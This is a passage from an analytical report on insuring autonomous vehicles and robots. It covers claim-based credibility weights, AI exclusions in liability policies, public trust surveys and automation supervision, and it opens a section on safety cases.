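Liability claims also reflect fault more closely than crash totals do. Waymo's crash totals include collisions that other drivers caused, whereas a liability claim succeeds mainly when the insured party was responsible. Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance, told NBC Bay Area that claims were "not a perfect metric", because insurers pay some of them for reasons other than responsibility. Jang notes that insurers usually classify private cars by where the owners live rather than where they drive, which weakens the human baseline.

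Swiss Re supplied claims data that Waymo could not have collected itself, so the study is more than a company's account of its own record. But Gode is one of its six authors, and Swiss Re insures risks like this one. The independent IIHS crash study is a useful check because it used a different method and also found a large reduction, with 68% fewer police-reportable crashes.

### How much weight the record earns

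Under the 1,082-claim rule, an insurer would give the fleet's record very little weight. Waymo's nine property-damage claims have a weight of 9%, so the insurer would reduce its estimate by only 8%, from about 3.0 claims per million miles to about 2.7. Yet a record this good would be unlikely if the true reduction were less than 77%. The weight depends only on how steady the fleet's own claim count is, so a safe fleet gets little weight because it has few claims. If the insurer based the weight on the 75 claims that the benchmark predicts, the weight would be 26% and the cut about 23%.

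At nine claims per 25.3 million miles, Waymo would need to drive about 3 billion miles to reach 1,082 claims. That would take nearly fifteen years at 4 million miles a week, and the software would change many times in that period.

Actuaries also have a more flexible method, the Bühlmann–Straub formula, which compares the differences between groups with the random variation inside each one:

$$Z = \frac{m}{m + K}$$

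Here $m$ is a city's mileage. $K$ is small if cities' crash rates really differ, which gives each city's own record more weight, and large if the differences are mostly chance. Jang applied the formula to 648 crashes that Waymo reported between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. The weights imply that $K$ is about 56 million miles, so a city needs that much driving before its own record gets half the weight. Phoenix, with 47 million miles, had a weight of 46%. Austin, with 7 million, had a weight of 12%, which moved its estimated rate from 10.2 crashes per million miles to 6.1, close to the four-city average of 5.6.

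These figures include every crash Waymo had to report, however minor and regardless of fault. The crash rate is about 13 times the rate of liability claims in the Swiss Re study. An insurer would need the claims themselves to set a price.

Crash rates are harder to forecast for a city where the fleet has never driven. Jang trained a small network to measure how similar cities are, using their roads, population and crash history, and based the forecast for a new city mostly on the cities that resemble it. The 95% range was 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles for Miami, a roughly 250-fold spread, and 0.14 to 8.3 for Boston. In tests that left out one of the four existing cities, the similarity measure did no better than a model that ignored it. Jang estimates that Waymo would have to operate in about twelve cities before any advantage became detectable.

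The middle estimates for the three new cities also look too low, at 0.7 to 1.2 crashes per million miles, since none of the four existing cities had a rate below 2.9. The model attributes a roughly sixfold increase to the software version named in about 99% of the crash reports, and the new-city forecasts appear to leave that increase out. The method could help an insurer explain how it reached a price, but these forecasts aren't ready to be used for pricing.

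### Prices and products in 2026

In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade launched a policy for Tesla owners in Arizona that charges about 50% less per mile while Tesla's Full Self-Driving software is steering, though a person still has to supervise the car. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Tesla gives Lemonade vehicle data that separates miles driven by the software from miles driven by the person, and that regulators and safety experts had raised concerns about the software.

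Lemonade's discount relies heavily on Tesla's data. Its website cites Tesla's own figures, including seven times fewer major collisions with the software engaged. If claims fell by the same factor, they would cost about 86% less. According to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile*, Lemonade's co-founder Shai Wininger said that Tesla's data, combined with Lemonade's own claims, showed the software made driving about twice as safe. That matches the discount but is much less than a factor of seven, which is a reason to be careful with the larger number, especially if drivers mostly use the software on easy roads.

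Tesla's own insurance business has fuller access to the same data but advertises a much smaller discount. According to Electrek, Tesla takes off at most 10%, only on certain parts of the policy, and only if the software drives at least half the miles. An owner who used the software for exactly half would save about 25% on Lemonade's mileage charges. This comparison slightly understates what Tesla offers, because Tesla also gives every mile under Full Self-Driving a perfect safety score, which lowers the premium over time. Neither discount measures the software's crash rate, and Lemonade may be willing to earn less at first to attract Tesla owners.

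Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Lemonade expects to cut its rates further as Tesla releases new software. Updates may well improve the car, but an insurer that plans only for rate cuts assumes that the updates will improve it.

Tokio Marine & Nichido Fire, a large Japanese insurer, announced a policy in October 2026 for wheeled, four-legged and humanoid robots, with premiums about 20% above those for conventional industrial equipment. The policy covers repairs, injuries and damage to others, and substitute workers while the robot is out of service. The higher premium could reflect more accidents, more expensive repairs, the cost of substitute workers or uncertainty about the risk, and the price alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

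Other insurers are adapting their policies to how people use the machines. China Pacific Insurance sells cover for humanoid robots by the day, week or month, to match rental periods. The People's Insurance Company of China covers a rental platform's robots without requiring a fixed address, because they move between customers. It therefore sets the price without knowing the robots' ODD in any detail.

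PYMNTS reports that Allianz Partners agreed in September 2026 to supply Waymo with motor fleet and product liability insurance for its robotaxi launches in London and Munich. The agreement shows that a large insurer will cover a driverless fleet in cities where the fleet has no claims record. The report gives no price, limit or deductible, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the risk Allianz took.

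### One update, many claims

Insurance works best when losses are independent. An insurer covering 10,000 cars, each with a 5% chance of a claim in a year, expects 500 claims. If the claims are independent, the total will be between about 457 and 543 in 19 years out of 20. With a million cars, the same range shrinks to less than 1% above or below the expected 50,000.

If all the cars run the same software, a faulty update could double the claim rate for every one of them. An insurer with 10,000 cars would then have 500 extra claims in a year, and one with a million cars would have 50,000. Covering more cars reduces the effect of random variation in claims, but not the effect of a fault that all the cars share.

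The damage from the update depends on how quickly somebody notices the fault. If the operator withdraws the update after a month, the smaller insurer has about 42 extra claims, roughly what it might get from an unlucky year. Central monitoring therefore gives a fleet such as Waymo's an advantage over robots scattered among hundreds of customers. It doesn't help when one event triggers the fault in many machines within hours, as happened when several of Waymo's cars drove into the same closed ramp.

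Axis Insurance covers production losses when a software update or sensor fault puts a robot out of action, even if nothing is physically damaged. Policies like this are particularly exposed to simultaneous claims, because a bad update from one robot maker could stop machines in all its customers' factories at once.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists independent losses among six conditions for a risk to be insurable. It describes reliance on a few large AI models as the clearest new obstacle, because a fault in one model could lead to claims against many businesses. *The coverage gap* (aicentral) quotes a similar warning from Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who thought insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, but not a shared failure that produced thousands of claims. Robots that run on the same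 general-purpose model would have this problem even if different companies built them.

### From the driver to the maker

A conventional motor policy assumes that a driver caused the crash. The verdict in *Benavides v. Tesla* shows how expensive it can be when a jury also blames the manufacturer. In 2019 a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged went through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides and seriously injuring her companion, Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a phone he had dropped.

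In August 2025 a federal jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal.

Insurers can estimate ordinary injury awards from thousands of earlier cases. Punitive damages depend on what a jury thinks of the company's conduct, so an insurer would have to judge how the company designed, tested and advertised the system, as well as how often it crashes. Some American states don't allow insurance to pay punitive damages at all. California requires manufacturers to show $5 million in insurance, a bond or their own funds before they operate driverless cars, and the verdict is more than 48 times that amount. A driverless car also has no driver to share the blame.

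When a defective product causes a crash, the insurer that pays the claim can usually try to recover the money from the manufacturer. This would be awkward for Lemonade, which would be seeking money from the company that supplies the data it uses to set prices.

### Who holds the data

Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) explains that insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents to predict their losses. Public databases don't provide it either. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* describes a study by Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen, who found that reported incidents and lawsuits grew by 29.7% to 62.2% a year, depending on the database. He warns against treating these growth rates as estimates of losses, since they also reflect more reporting and wider use of AI. To work out how often incidents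 happen, an insurer also needs to know how many miles or hours the systems operated, and usually only the operators have that data.

Eling also found that the rate of physical harm in one database was more than twice as high for systems without human oversight as for fully supervised ones. Supervision may prevent harm, but the two groups may also contain different kinds of machines, so an insurer could not set a discount for supervision from this figure.

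Lemonade has better information than most insurers. Electrek reports that Lemonade receives second-by-second data through Tesla's systems and takes the software version into account, so it could in principle price each release separately. But it depends on Tesla for that data. Its strongest independent check is its own claims, which will accumulate slowly. If Full Self-Driving led to 1.5 property-damage claims per million miles, Lemonade would need about 720 million miles with the software engaged to reach 1,082 claims.

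### Silent cover

Many losses from learned controllers fall under policies that never mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) notes that accidents involving autonomous vehicles often fit naturally within general liability or product liability insurance. A factory whose robot injures a visitor may therefore be covered even if its insurer never considered the robot's software when setting the price.

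Leung and colleagues compare insurers' problem with AI to "silent cyber", in which companies claimed for cyberattack losses under policies not written with such attacks in mind. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, the Lloyd's of London insurance market pushed insurers to state whether their policies covered cyber losses. Some insurers are now doing the same for AI, mostly by excluding it.

In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording most American commercial insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest one for general liability policies, the standard cover for businesses that injure someone or damage property, removes cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI (PropertyCasualty360, 2025). Another removes cover only for claims such as defamation and leaves physical injury covered, so a buyer has to check which one a policy contains.

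It is hard to say how many policies have changed. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions in 49 states by mid-2026, but describes the rollout as limited. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) suggests that it is well under way. A filing normally lets an insurer use a form in one state, so a single insurer could account for 49 filings and use the form on thousands of policies or none. The filings show that insurers want the option to use these exclusions, but not how many customers have lost cover.

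Some insurers have gone further than Verisk. AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have each asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims. Berkley's proposed exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including in products that merely contain it. AIG told a regulator that it had no plans to use its exclusion immediately.

### Does a generative AI exclusion apply to a robot?

The answer depends mostly on Verisk's definition of generative AI, which Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) repeats for product liability policies. The definition covers a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, "with the ability to create content or responses". Its examples are text, images, audio, video and code, but it isn't limited to them.

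A hand-written lane keeper is clearly outside this definition, because it wasn't trained on data. The NVIDIA steering network is a less clear case, because it learned from data and outputs a steering angle for each camera image, which an insurer could call a response. The policyholder would reply that all the listed examples are things people read, watch, hear or run, and that nobody would ordinarily call a steering network generative. American courts usually resolve real ambiguity in an exclusion against the insurer, so the policyholder would have a good argument.

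That argument is much weaker for a robot whose controller started as a large language model. Such a controller can turn a spoken instruction and a camera image into movement commands in much the same way as it would produce words, and it may still be able to write text. The definition refers to what the system can create, so an insurer could argue that the exclusion applies even when the robot's arm caused the injury and text played no part.

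The words "arising out of" widen the exclusion further. If the arm's gripper snaps from metal fatigue and drops a load on a visitor while the model is moving the arm, an insurer could argue that the injury had some connection with the model, even though the model worked correctly. Bloomberg Law advises policyholders to ask for wording that requires more than an incidental link. Courts have had little time to interpret forms that took effect in January 2026, so it is still unclear how broadly they will read this one.

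The exclusion matters less for robotaxis than for factories, warehouses and robot makers. Standard general liability policies already exclude injuries from cars that the business operates, which fall under motor insurance.

Berkley's definition is easier to apply. Reuters (2025) observes that even a statistical model might qualify, since the definition includes machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate output. The steering network does this. A policyholder whose liability policy contains this wording should assume that it excludes every learned controller.

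A dedicated AI policy may not fill the gap left by the new exclusions. Some policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law. An update could therefore take a robot outside the policy. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, and few owners of a neural network could explain theirs. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that no admitted product, meaning one from a state-licensed insurer, replaces the cover that the new exclusions remove.

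### Who gains from the warnings

RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined AI incidents, US lawsuits, state laws and insurers' filings. Misinformation was the most common type of incident, and most of the lawsuits concerned intellectual property. RAND also identified five ways AI could cause accumulation losses (many claims from a common cause) across several types of insurance. The pattern of incidents suggests that insurers are writing exclusions mainly with chatbots and copied content in mind. As a side effect, robot owners may lose cover for physical injuries.

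According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance, found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is in silent cover, so insurers have largely not priced it. AIUC estimated that an AI catastrophe might cause around $100 billion in direct damage and trillions in wider economic losses. Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI co-authored the analysis.

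Some people in the industry called the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new insurance. AIUC benefits if businesses decide that their current policies are inadequate. Its co-founder Rajiv Dattani said that fear of liability was holding back the use of AI at large companies, so AI developers also stand to gain customers if insurance becomes easier to get. Insurers that have sold many ordinary policies have a reason to dismiss the warnings, since taking them seriously could mean holding more capital or rewriting contracts.

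The 90% figure can be roughly right without being alarming, because dedicated AI policies are new and almost all exposure would be in older policies, however small the risk. The figure measures how much of the exposure insurers have not named, and gives little idea of what they will have to pay. For cars, silent cover may work tolerably well while fleets are small, because crashes show up in claims and insurers can adjust the next year's price. The accumulation problem is more serious, and RAND, which does not sell insurance, also considers it important.

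### What a premium reveals

A premium combines claim frequency, average claim cost and the insurer's charge for expenses, margin and uncertainty, which a buyer would want to see separately. Suppose two fleets each pay 10 cents a mile. One makes 5 claims per million miles at an average of $12,000, which costs 6 cents a mile, and the insurer adds 4 cents for expenses and margin. The other makes 1 claim per million miles at $20,000, which costs 2 cents a mile, and the insurer adds 8 cents because the fleet has so little history. The second fleet pays the same price despite making a fifth as many claims. Repair costs alone can have a large effect on premiums, and may help explain why PYMNTS puts full cover for a Tesla at $4,512 a year, against a national average of $3,037.

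Premiums reflect losses only up to the policy limit, so they can understate the cost of the worst crashes. If a rare fault caused one crash per billion miles and each crash cost $100 million, it would add 10 cents a mile to the true cost. An insurer with a $5 million limit would charge only half a cent a mile for it. A low premium on such a policy is therefore almost no evidence that catastrophic faults are absent.

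Premiums also reflect little of the behaviour that hasn't led to a claim, such as Waymo's cars passing stopped school buses. An insurer could have raised its price after reading about this, but the standard calculation would not have required it to.

A policy's conditions can reveal more than its price. A procurer can ask whether the cover continues after a software update, how large the deductible is, and whether the insurer examined the machine or only the supplier's summary. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers often price AI policies by using simulations to test how likely errors are, which amounts to an audit. It also reports that AI companies use these policies to reassure regulators and investors, even when the limit is far below the possible loss. Munich Re's limit for errors by AI models is up to $50 million. A policy is stronger evidence if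 the insurer would lose a lot by being wrong and the procurer can read the test results. Otherwise the procurer learns only that an insurer accepted part of the risk for the length of the policy, often a year.

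## Surveys and experiments on how users and the public trust autonomous systems

An insurer can ask a supplier for test results before setting a price, but passengers and pedestrians rarely see such evidence, so they act on how much they trust the machine. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people working with automation, treats trust as an attitude: the expectation that a person or machine will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you could be harmed. Trustworthiness is how well the machine actually does the job. People may trust a car less even as it becomes safer, or trust it more because of an advertisement.

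Lee and See also distinguish trust from reliance, which is a behaviour. Trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it. A driver may trust a lane-keeping system but leave it off because switching it on is a nuisance, and an overloaded operator may rely on a system they have doubts about.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's abilities, and distrust falls short of them. Overtrust encourages misuse, which means relying on automation where it doesn't work. Lee and See's examples include the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew didn't step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and undermined their benefits.

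Trust can be right on average but still badly calibrated. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 km on dry roads and once in 1,000 km in snow. An owner who trusts it equally in both relies on it too much in snow, too little on dry roads, or both. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely trust follows such differences, and "functional specificity" for whether people distinguish between a machine's functions. A poll that asks about "driverless cars" in general cannot measure either.

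### What people tell pollsters

Most Americans don't want to ride in a driverless car. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, 43% of whom would be "not at all" comfortable riding in one. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* reports a similar survey of 8,567 adults in February and March. About 25% would feel comfortable riding alone in an autonomous vehicle, and 22% would feel comfortable walking or cycling near one. The second figure matters because pedestrians and cyclists can't choose whether to be near these vehicles.

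Trust is lower still in Britain. YouGov asked 1,000 adults in October 2025 how much they would trust driverless taxis, and 44% answered "not at all". In 2026 it asked people in eight countries how comfortable they would feel riding in a self-driving car. Auto Express's *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* reports that respondents in Britain were the least comfortable and those in Singapore the most. *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026), a YouGov survey of 1,053 Londoners for the Greater London Authority, asked whether they supported or opposed "in principle" the use of autonomous vehicles in London.

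| Place and date | Question | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, February 2026 (Pew Research Center) | Comfortable riding in one? | 23% | 71% |
| US, 2026 (YouGov) | Comfortable riding in one? | 31% | 63% |
| Britain, October 2025 (YouGov) | Trust driverless taxis? | 17% | 79% |
| Britain, 2026 (YouGov) | Comfortable riding in one? | 20% | 73% |
| London, June 2026 (GLA) | Support their use in London? | 29% | 42% |
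| Singapore, 2026 (YouGov) | Comfortable riding in one? | 43% | 44% |

The two American results differ by eight points on nearly the same question, so it is safer to compare countries within one poll. Differences in wording can change the result much more. Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* covers a 2026 survey by Cox Automotive, a company that serves the car trade, in which 55% were "open to" using robotaxis. People can be open to something that would make them nervous. But 18% of Cox's respondents had already used a robotaxi, against 5% in Pew's survey and 7% in Batur and Pendyala's. Chance cannot explain a gap that large, so I would not treat the Cox sample as nationally representative.

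The worries people report also tend to depend on what a poll asks. Auto Express concludes that Britons fear job losses most, since more than 60% expected driverless vehicles to have a negative effect on jobs. But when Londoners could pick up to three concerns from a list, only 25% chose jobs, while 48% chose the vehicle's ability to respond to unexpected situations.

Stated attitudes are a weak guide to behaviour. In a YouGov survey, 85% of Britons said they would choose a taxi with a human driver over a driverless one if price and convenience were the same. An operator can infer little from this about what people would choose if the driverless taxi cost less or arrived five minutes sooner.

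### Ten years of American fear

For about a decade, the American Automobile Association (AAA) has asked drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Fortune (2017) and Hawkins's *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says* report the early results. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* covers the 2023 survey, and FI Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) covers the latest two surveys in the table.

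| AAA survey | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 78% |
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| 2018, after several widely reported crashes | 73% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

Small changes in this series mean little. Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* gives a margin of error of 4.4 points for 2025. The margin on the difference between two such surveys is about 6 points, so chance could explain the fall from 66% to 61% but not the 13-point rise in 2023.

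The 2018 rise in fear followed crashes that included the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. Hawkins links the two, which is plausible, but fear was still lower than in early 2017. The later figures fit this explanation less well. The big jump came before a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, and fear went from 68% to 66% between the surveys before and after that crash. In Britain, an earlier YouGov poll, taken when Tesla Autopilot crashes were in the news, found 73% uncomfortable as passengers, the same figure as in 2026. It used a different panel, so the match is only rough evidence that opinion there has not changed.

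### People who have ridden in one

In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 72% of people who had ridden in an autonomous vehicle would feel comfortable riding alone, against 21% of those who had not. Pew asked a stricter question and found that 40% of riders would be extremely or very comfortable, against 5% of non-riders. Pew's sample contained only about 250 riders, so its 40% could be off by about 6 points, but this is small compared with the 35-point gap.

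People who have ridden in an autonomous vehicle may be more comfortable with the technology because the ride won them over, or because people who were already comfortable are the ones who book rides. Batur and Pendyala's figures imply that about 20% of comfortable Americans have taken such a ride, compared with about 2.6% of everyone else. If comfortable people were already about eight times as likely to take a ride, that would explain the whole gap without anyone changing their mind. I find that ratio quite believable for a paid service that nervous people can avoid.

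Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) reports that when Cox asked riders directly about the change, 83% said they had a higher opinion of autonomous vehicles after riding in one. This is better evidence that rides change attitudes, although it depends on riders' memory of their earlier opinion, and the novelty of a first ride may wear off. An operator could test this by offering free rides to a random half of a group of volunteers and surveying both halves a few months later.

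Even if rides raise trust, they don't calibrate it to the car's safety. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a five-mile trip has about a 1 in 300,000 chance of an injury crash. A fleet ten times as dangerous as human drivers would still complete 99.98% of such trips without one. A passenger can fairly judge from one trip whether the car brakes smoothly, but the trip would have felt the same in a much more dangerous fleet.

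Riders still have some reservations. Three in four Americans want to be able to take manual control if something goes wrong, and Batur and Pendyala found that riders wanted this as much as non-riders did.

### Do better safety statistics raise public trust?

Companies that publish crash rates often hope the data will reduce public fear of self-driving cars. AAA's annual poll gives this idea some support, since fear fell from 68% in 2023 to 61% in 2025, while Waymo was publishing its first comparisons with human drivers. But fear was lower in 2022, at 55%, when the public had much less evidence of safety. More people had also ridden in self-driving cars by 2025, and the poll cannot separate the effect of those rides from that of the published data.

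Other findings suggest that the statistics have little effect on people or don't address their concerns. Among people in the Cox survey who had never used a robotaxi, 64% would want an autonomous vehicle to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. Waymo's record on injury crashes would meet most interpretations of that standard. Yet *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, doubt the safety of robotaxi services. Only 5% of the 1,280 residents interviewed between February and May had recently used one.

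Local experience doesn't push opinion in one direction. In a poll by SAVE-US, a campaign group that wants tighter regulation, 36% of people in Austin thought autonomous vehicles were safe, against 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston (Fox 7 Austin's *Poll*), although Austin is one of the cities where Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses.

Some of the public's doubt is also reasonable. Londoners' most common concern was how the vehicles respond to unexpected situations, and the recalls for flooded roads and police signals showed that a good average crash rate is weak evidence about those. For the same reason, I don't think a regulator should treat a rise in trust as a success in itself. An experiment could show a random half of a sample the crash figures for one service, then ask both halves how much they trust that service and a different one with no published mileage. If the figures raised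 trust in both services equally, they would have made people more trusting without making them better judges.

### Supervising a machine that is usually right

Drivers of partially automated cars must watch the road and continuously judge the software as it steers and brakes, taking over when it errs. They cannot learn from their own experience how closely to watch. Driving 15,000 km in a year without a dangerous software error shows, by the $3/r$ rule, only that such errors happen less than about once in 5,000 km. Burton and colleagues use a benchmark for human drivers of one collision in 3.85 million km.

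A better system can make the car and driver together less safe if the driver relaxes. As an invented example, suppose the software makes a dangerous error every 1,000 km and an alert driver catches 99% of them, so one gets through every 100,000 km. The next version makes an error only every 10,000 km, but the driver has relaxed and now catches 80%, so one gets through every 50,000 km. The new version is safer only if the driver still catches more than 90%. A supplier who quotes only the software's error rate has therefore not shown how safe the car and driver are together.

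Accidents show that professionals also fail to supervise automation. Lee and See describe airline pilots who trusted their autopilot and failed to take manual control as it crashed their Airbus A320. Uber's operator in Tempe was looking at her phone before the crash. Such accidents can't give a failure rate, because nobody reports the times when a supervisor caught the error.

Takeover time is the usual measure of how quickly a driver can recover. A car at 108 km/h covers 30 metres a second, so it travels 60 metres if the driver needs 2 seconds and 180 metres if the driver needs 6. Takeover time is normally measured from a warning, which is often the wrong starting point for a learned controller because software cannot warn of a hazard it has not recognised. In Tempe the alert came too late to help a driver who depended on it. A driver can also grab the wheel without understanding the situation,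 so an experiment should record whether the driver avoided the hazard as well as how quickly they took the wheel.

Simulators let researchers stage such emergencies safely and repeat them exactly, but they are less realistic than real driving. A one-hour session at 100 km/h with three failures has one failure every 33 km. If the real system fails once every 10,000 km, the simulated failures are 300 times too frequent. Participants who expect trouble will watch more closely than owners in their second year, and they also know that they cannot be hurt. Cameras in customers' cars avoid both problems and let researchers see the novelty wear off over months, but they capture few emergencies. A hundred drivers covering 15,000 km each would meet about 150 failures if the system failed once every 10,000 km, but only one or two if it failed once every million.

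### Trust after one visible error

People often lose trust in a machine after seeing it make one mistake, and it is tempting to call this an overreaction. Whether it is depends on what they knew before. Suppose a user thinks there is a 90% chance that a car errs on one trip in 1,000, and a 10% chance that it errs on one in 50. If it errs on the first trip, the probability that it is the bad car becomes

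$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.02}{0.1 \times 0.02 + 0.9 \times 0.001} \approx 69\%$$

If the same error comes after 200 trips without one, the probability that the car is bad is only about 5%, because a bad car would almost certainly have made an error sooner. A new user who stops using the car after an error and a regular user who is unconcerned may both be behaving sensibly. After a software update, the regular user should react more like the new user, because the 200 trips were made with the old version.

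How much trust should fall after an error also depends on the kind of error. A well-calibrated passenger whose car brakes for a plastic bag would learn something about its perception in that sort of scene, but little about its lane keeping. Experimenters who measure only whether trust fell cannot tell whether the drop was sensible or excessive, because that depends on how often the system actually fails and in which situations.

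Public opinion does not seem to be this specific. Hawkins describes trust falling in self-driving cars as a whole after Uber's crash in Tempe, although other companies used different software and supervision. A company with a good record can lose trust because of a competitor's crash.

### Explanations and displayed confidence

Displaying the confidence of a car's perception software could help the driver catch its errors. Suppose the software makes 10 dangerous errors in 10,000 encounters and a half-attentive driver catches 5 of them. The designers add a display that flags the 200 encounters in which the software's confidence is lowest. The driver now catches 90% of the errors in flagged encounters but stops watching the rest. If 8 of the 10 errors occur in flagged encounters, the driver misses an average of 2.8 instead of 5. If only 4 do, the driver misses an average of 6.4, which is worse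 than having no display. The display reduces the number of missed errors only if more than about 5.6 of the 10 occur in flagged encounters.

So the value of the display depends on whether the network's confidence drops when it is about to fail. The supplier can measure this on the network alone, before involving any drivers. A drop is doubtful when the network fails because it does not recognise the situation, as in KataGo's losses to the ring attack.

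Explanations raise a similar difficulty, because a message such as "slowing for cyclist" describes what the software has detected but not what it has missed. It can rightly reassure a passenger when the cyclist is there, but it can also reassure them wrongly when the software has missed a second cyclist. Designers can also explain how the system works in general, or how well it performs in given conditions. Performance figures seem more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the system in snow.

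To find out whether an explanation improves calibration, experimenters have to measure reliance separately for cases where the system is right and cases where it is wrong. For example, people might accept 80% of a system's correct decisions and 60% of its wrong ones without explanations, but 95% and 85% with them. Trust has risen and a satisfaction survey would show excellent results, but people have become worse at telling good decisions from bad, because the gap between the two acceptance rates has fallen from 20 points to 10.

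### Names and marketing

Drivers form some beliefs about a system from its name, before their first trip. In AAA's 2023 survey, 22% of Americans expected driver-support systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to drive the car without any supervision, which none of these systems can do. The figure doesn't isolate the effect of the name, because some people might expect the same of a system called "lane assist". It also measures belief, and drivers who expect this may still watch the road.

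California acted against Tesla over the wording of its advertising alone. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) explains that from May 2021 Tesla advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and described a system that could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", although the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles. The DMV filed its accusations in November 2023, and in December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that the terms were misleading. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to avoid the dealer suspension.

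The California DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing. Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Electrek reports that Tesla discontinued Autopilot as a stand-alone product in the United States and Canada in January 2026, which also steered owners towards the paid Full Self-Driving subscription.

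By then the advertisements were more than four years old, and many owners had learned the old name. The DMV's announcements compare the words with what the cars could do, but do not measure how the words affected anyone's driving. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* considered a crash with Autopilot engaged, but the driver had also dropped his phone, and a single case cannot separate the influence of the name from that of the distraction.

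The UK government consulted from June to September 2025 on which terms to reserve for vehicles it has authorised as self-driving. Mondaq (2026) lists five terms proposed in the consultation, and the final regulations name eight: "automated", "automated driving", "autonomous", "autonomous driving", "drive autonomously", "drive itself", "driverless" and "self-driving". Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026) gives 7 January 2027 as the expected start date, with penalties of up to two years in prison and an unlimited fine. Makers may still call a single feature "autonomous emergency braking", provided they don't suggest that the whole car drives itself.

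"Autopilot", the word California objected to most, isn't on Britain's list of restricted terms, but it could still fall under a broader offence covering any marketing likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself. Connected Automated Driving's *New regulation to protect terms used to describe self-driving vehicles* notes that "robotaxi" and "AI driver" will also fall under this offence. "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" satisfied the California DMV but contains a term restricted in Britain, so Tesla would probably need authorisation or a different name there.

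The Department for Transport wants to reduce over-reliance on driver assistance and to build public trust in order to increase adoption, according to its reasons quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Car makers face ‘self-driving’ marketing restrictions in Britain*. A ban on misleading names serves the first aim fairly directly, at least for new buyers. It can do less about the over-reliance that grows over months in which the software makes no visible mistake, since owners who have read an accurate brochure go through those months too. Manufacturers could find out how much the names matter by comparing how often drivers look away from the road in cars sold before and after January 2027, if they record this and are willing to share it.

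## Safety cases: combining the evidence and testing the argument

A procurer has to weigh mileage, proofs, simulations, recall reports and insurance terms together. Each covers only part of what the machine will do, and there may be gaps between them. A safety case sets out how the evidence is supposed to fit together, so that a reviewer can look for gaps.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

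*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement, and evidence as an artefact, such as a test report, that establishes facts. An argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim.

In a safety case for the braking guard described earlier, the claim is that a shuttle won't hit a stationary obstacle. The argument is that its sensors detect obstacles at 50 metres and it can stop in 43. The evidence consists of sensor trials, brake tests and the proof. The argument also assumes that the brakes can slow the shuttle at 6 m/s², which is false on a wet road. This assumption is easy to overlook in a long test report, but a safety case should state it next to the claim that depends on it.

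Engineers often draw the case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The main claim is at the top, smaller claims branch out below it, and each branch ends in evidence. Separate boxes hold the assumptions and the conditions under which a claim applies. Engineers can reuse a successful argument as a pattern, which is a diagram with blanks for the details of a new system. This saves work but can be dangerous if the old argument doesn't suit the new system.

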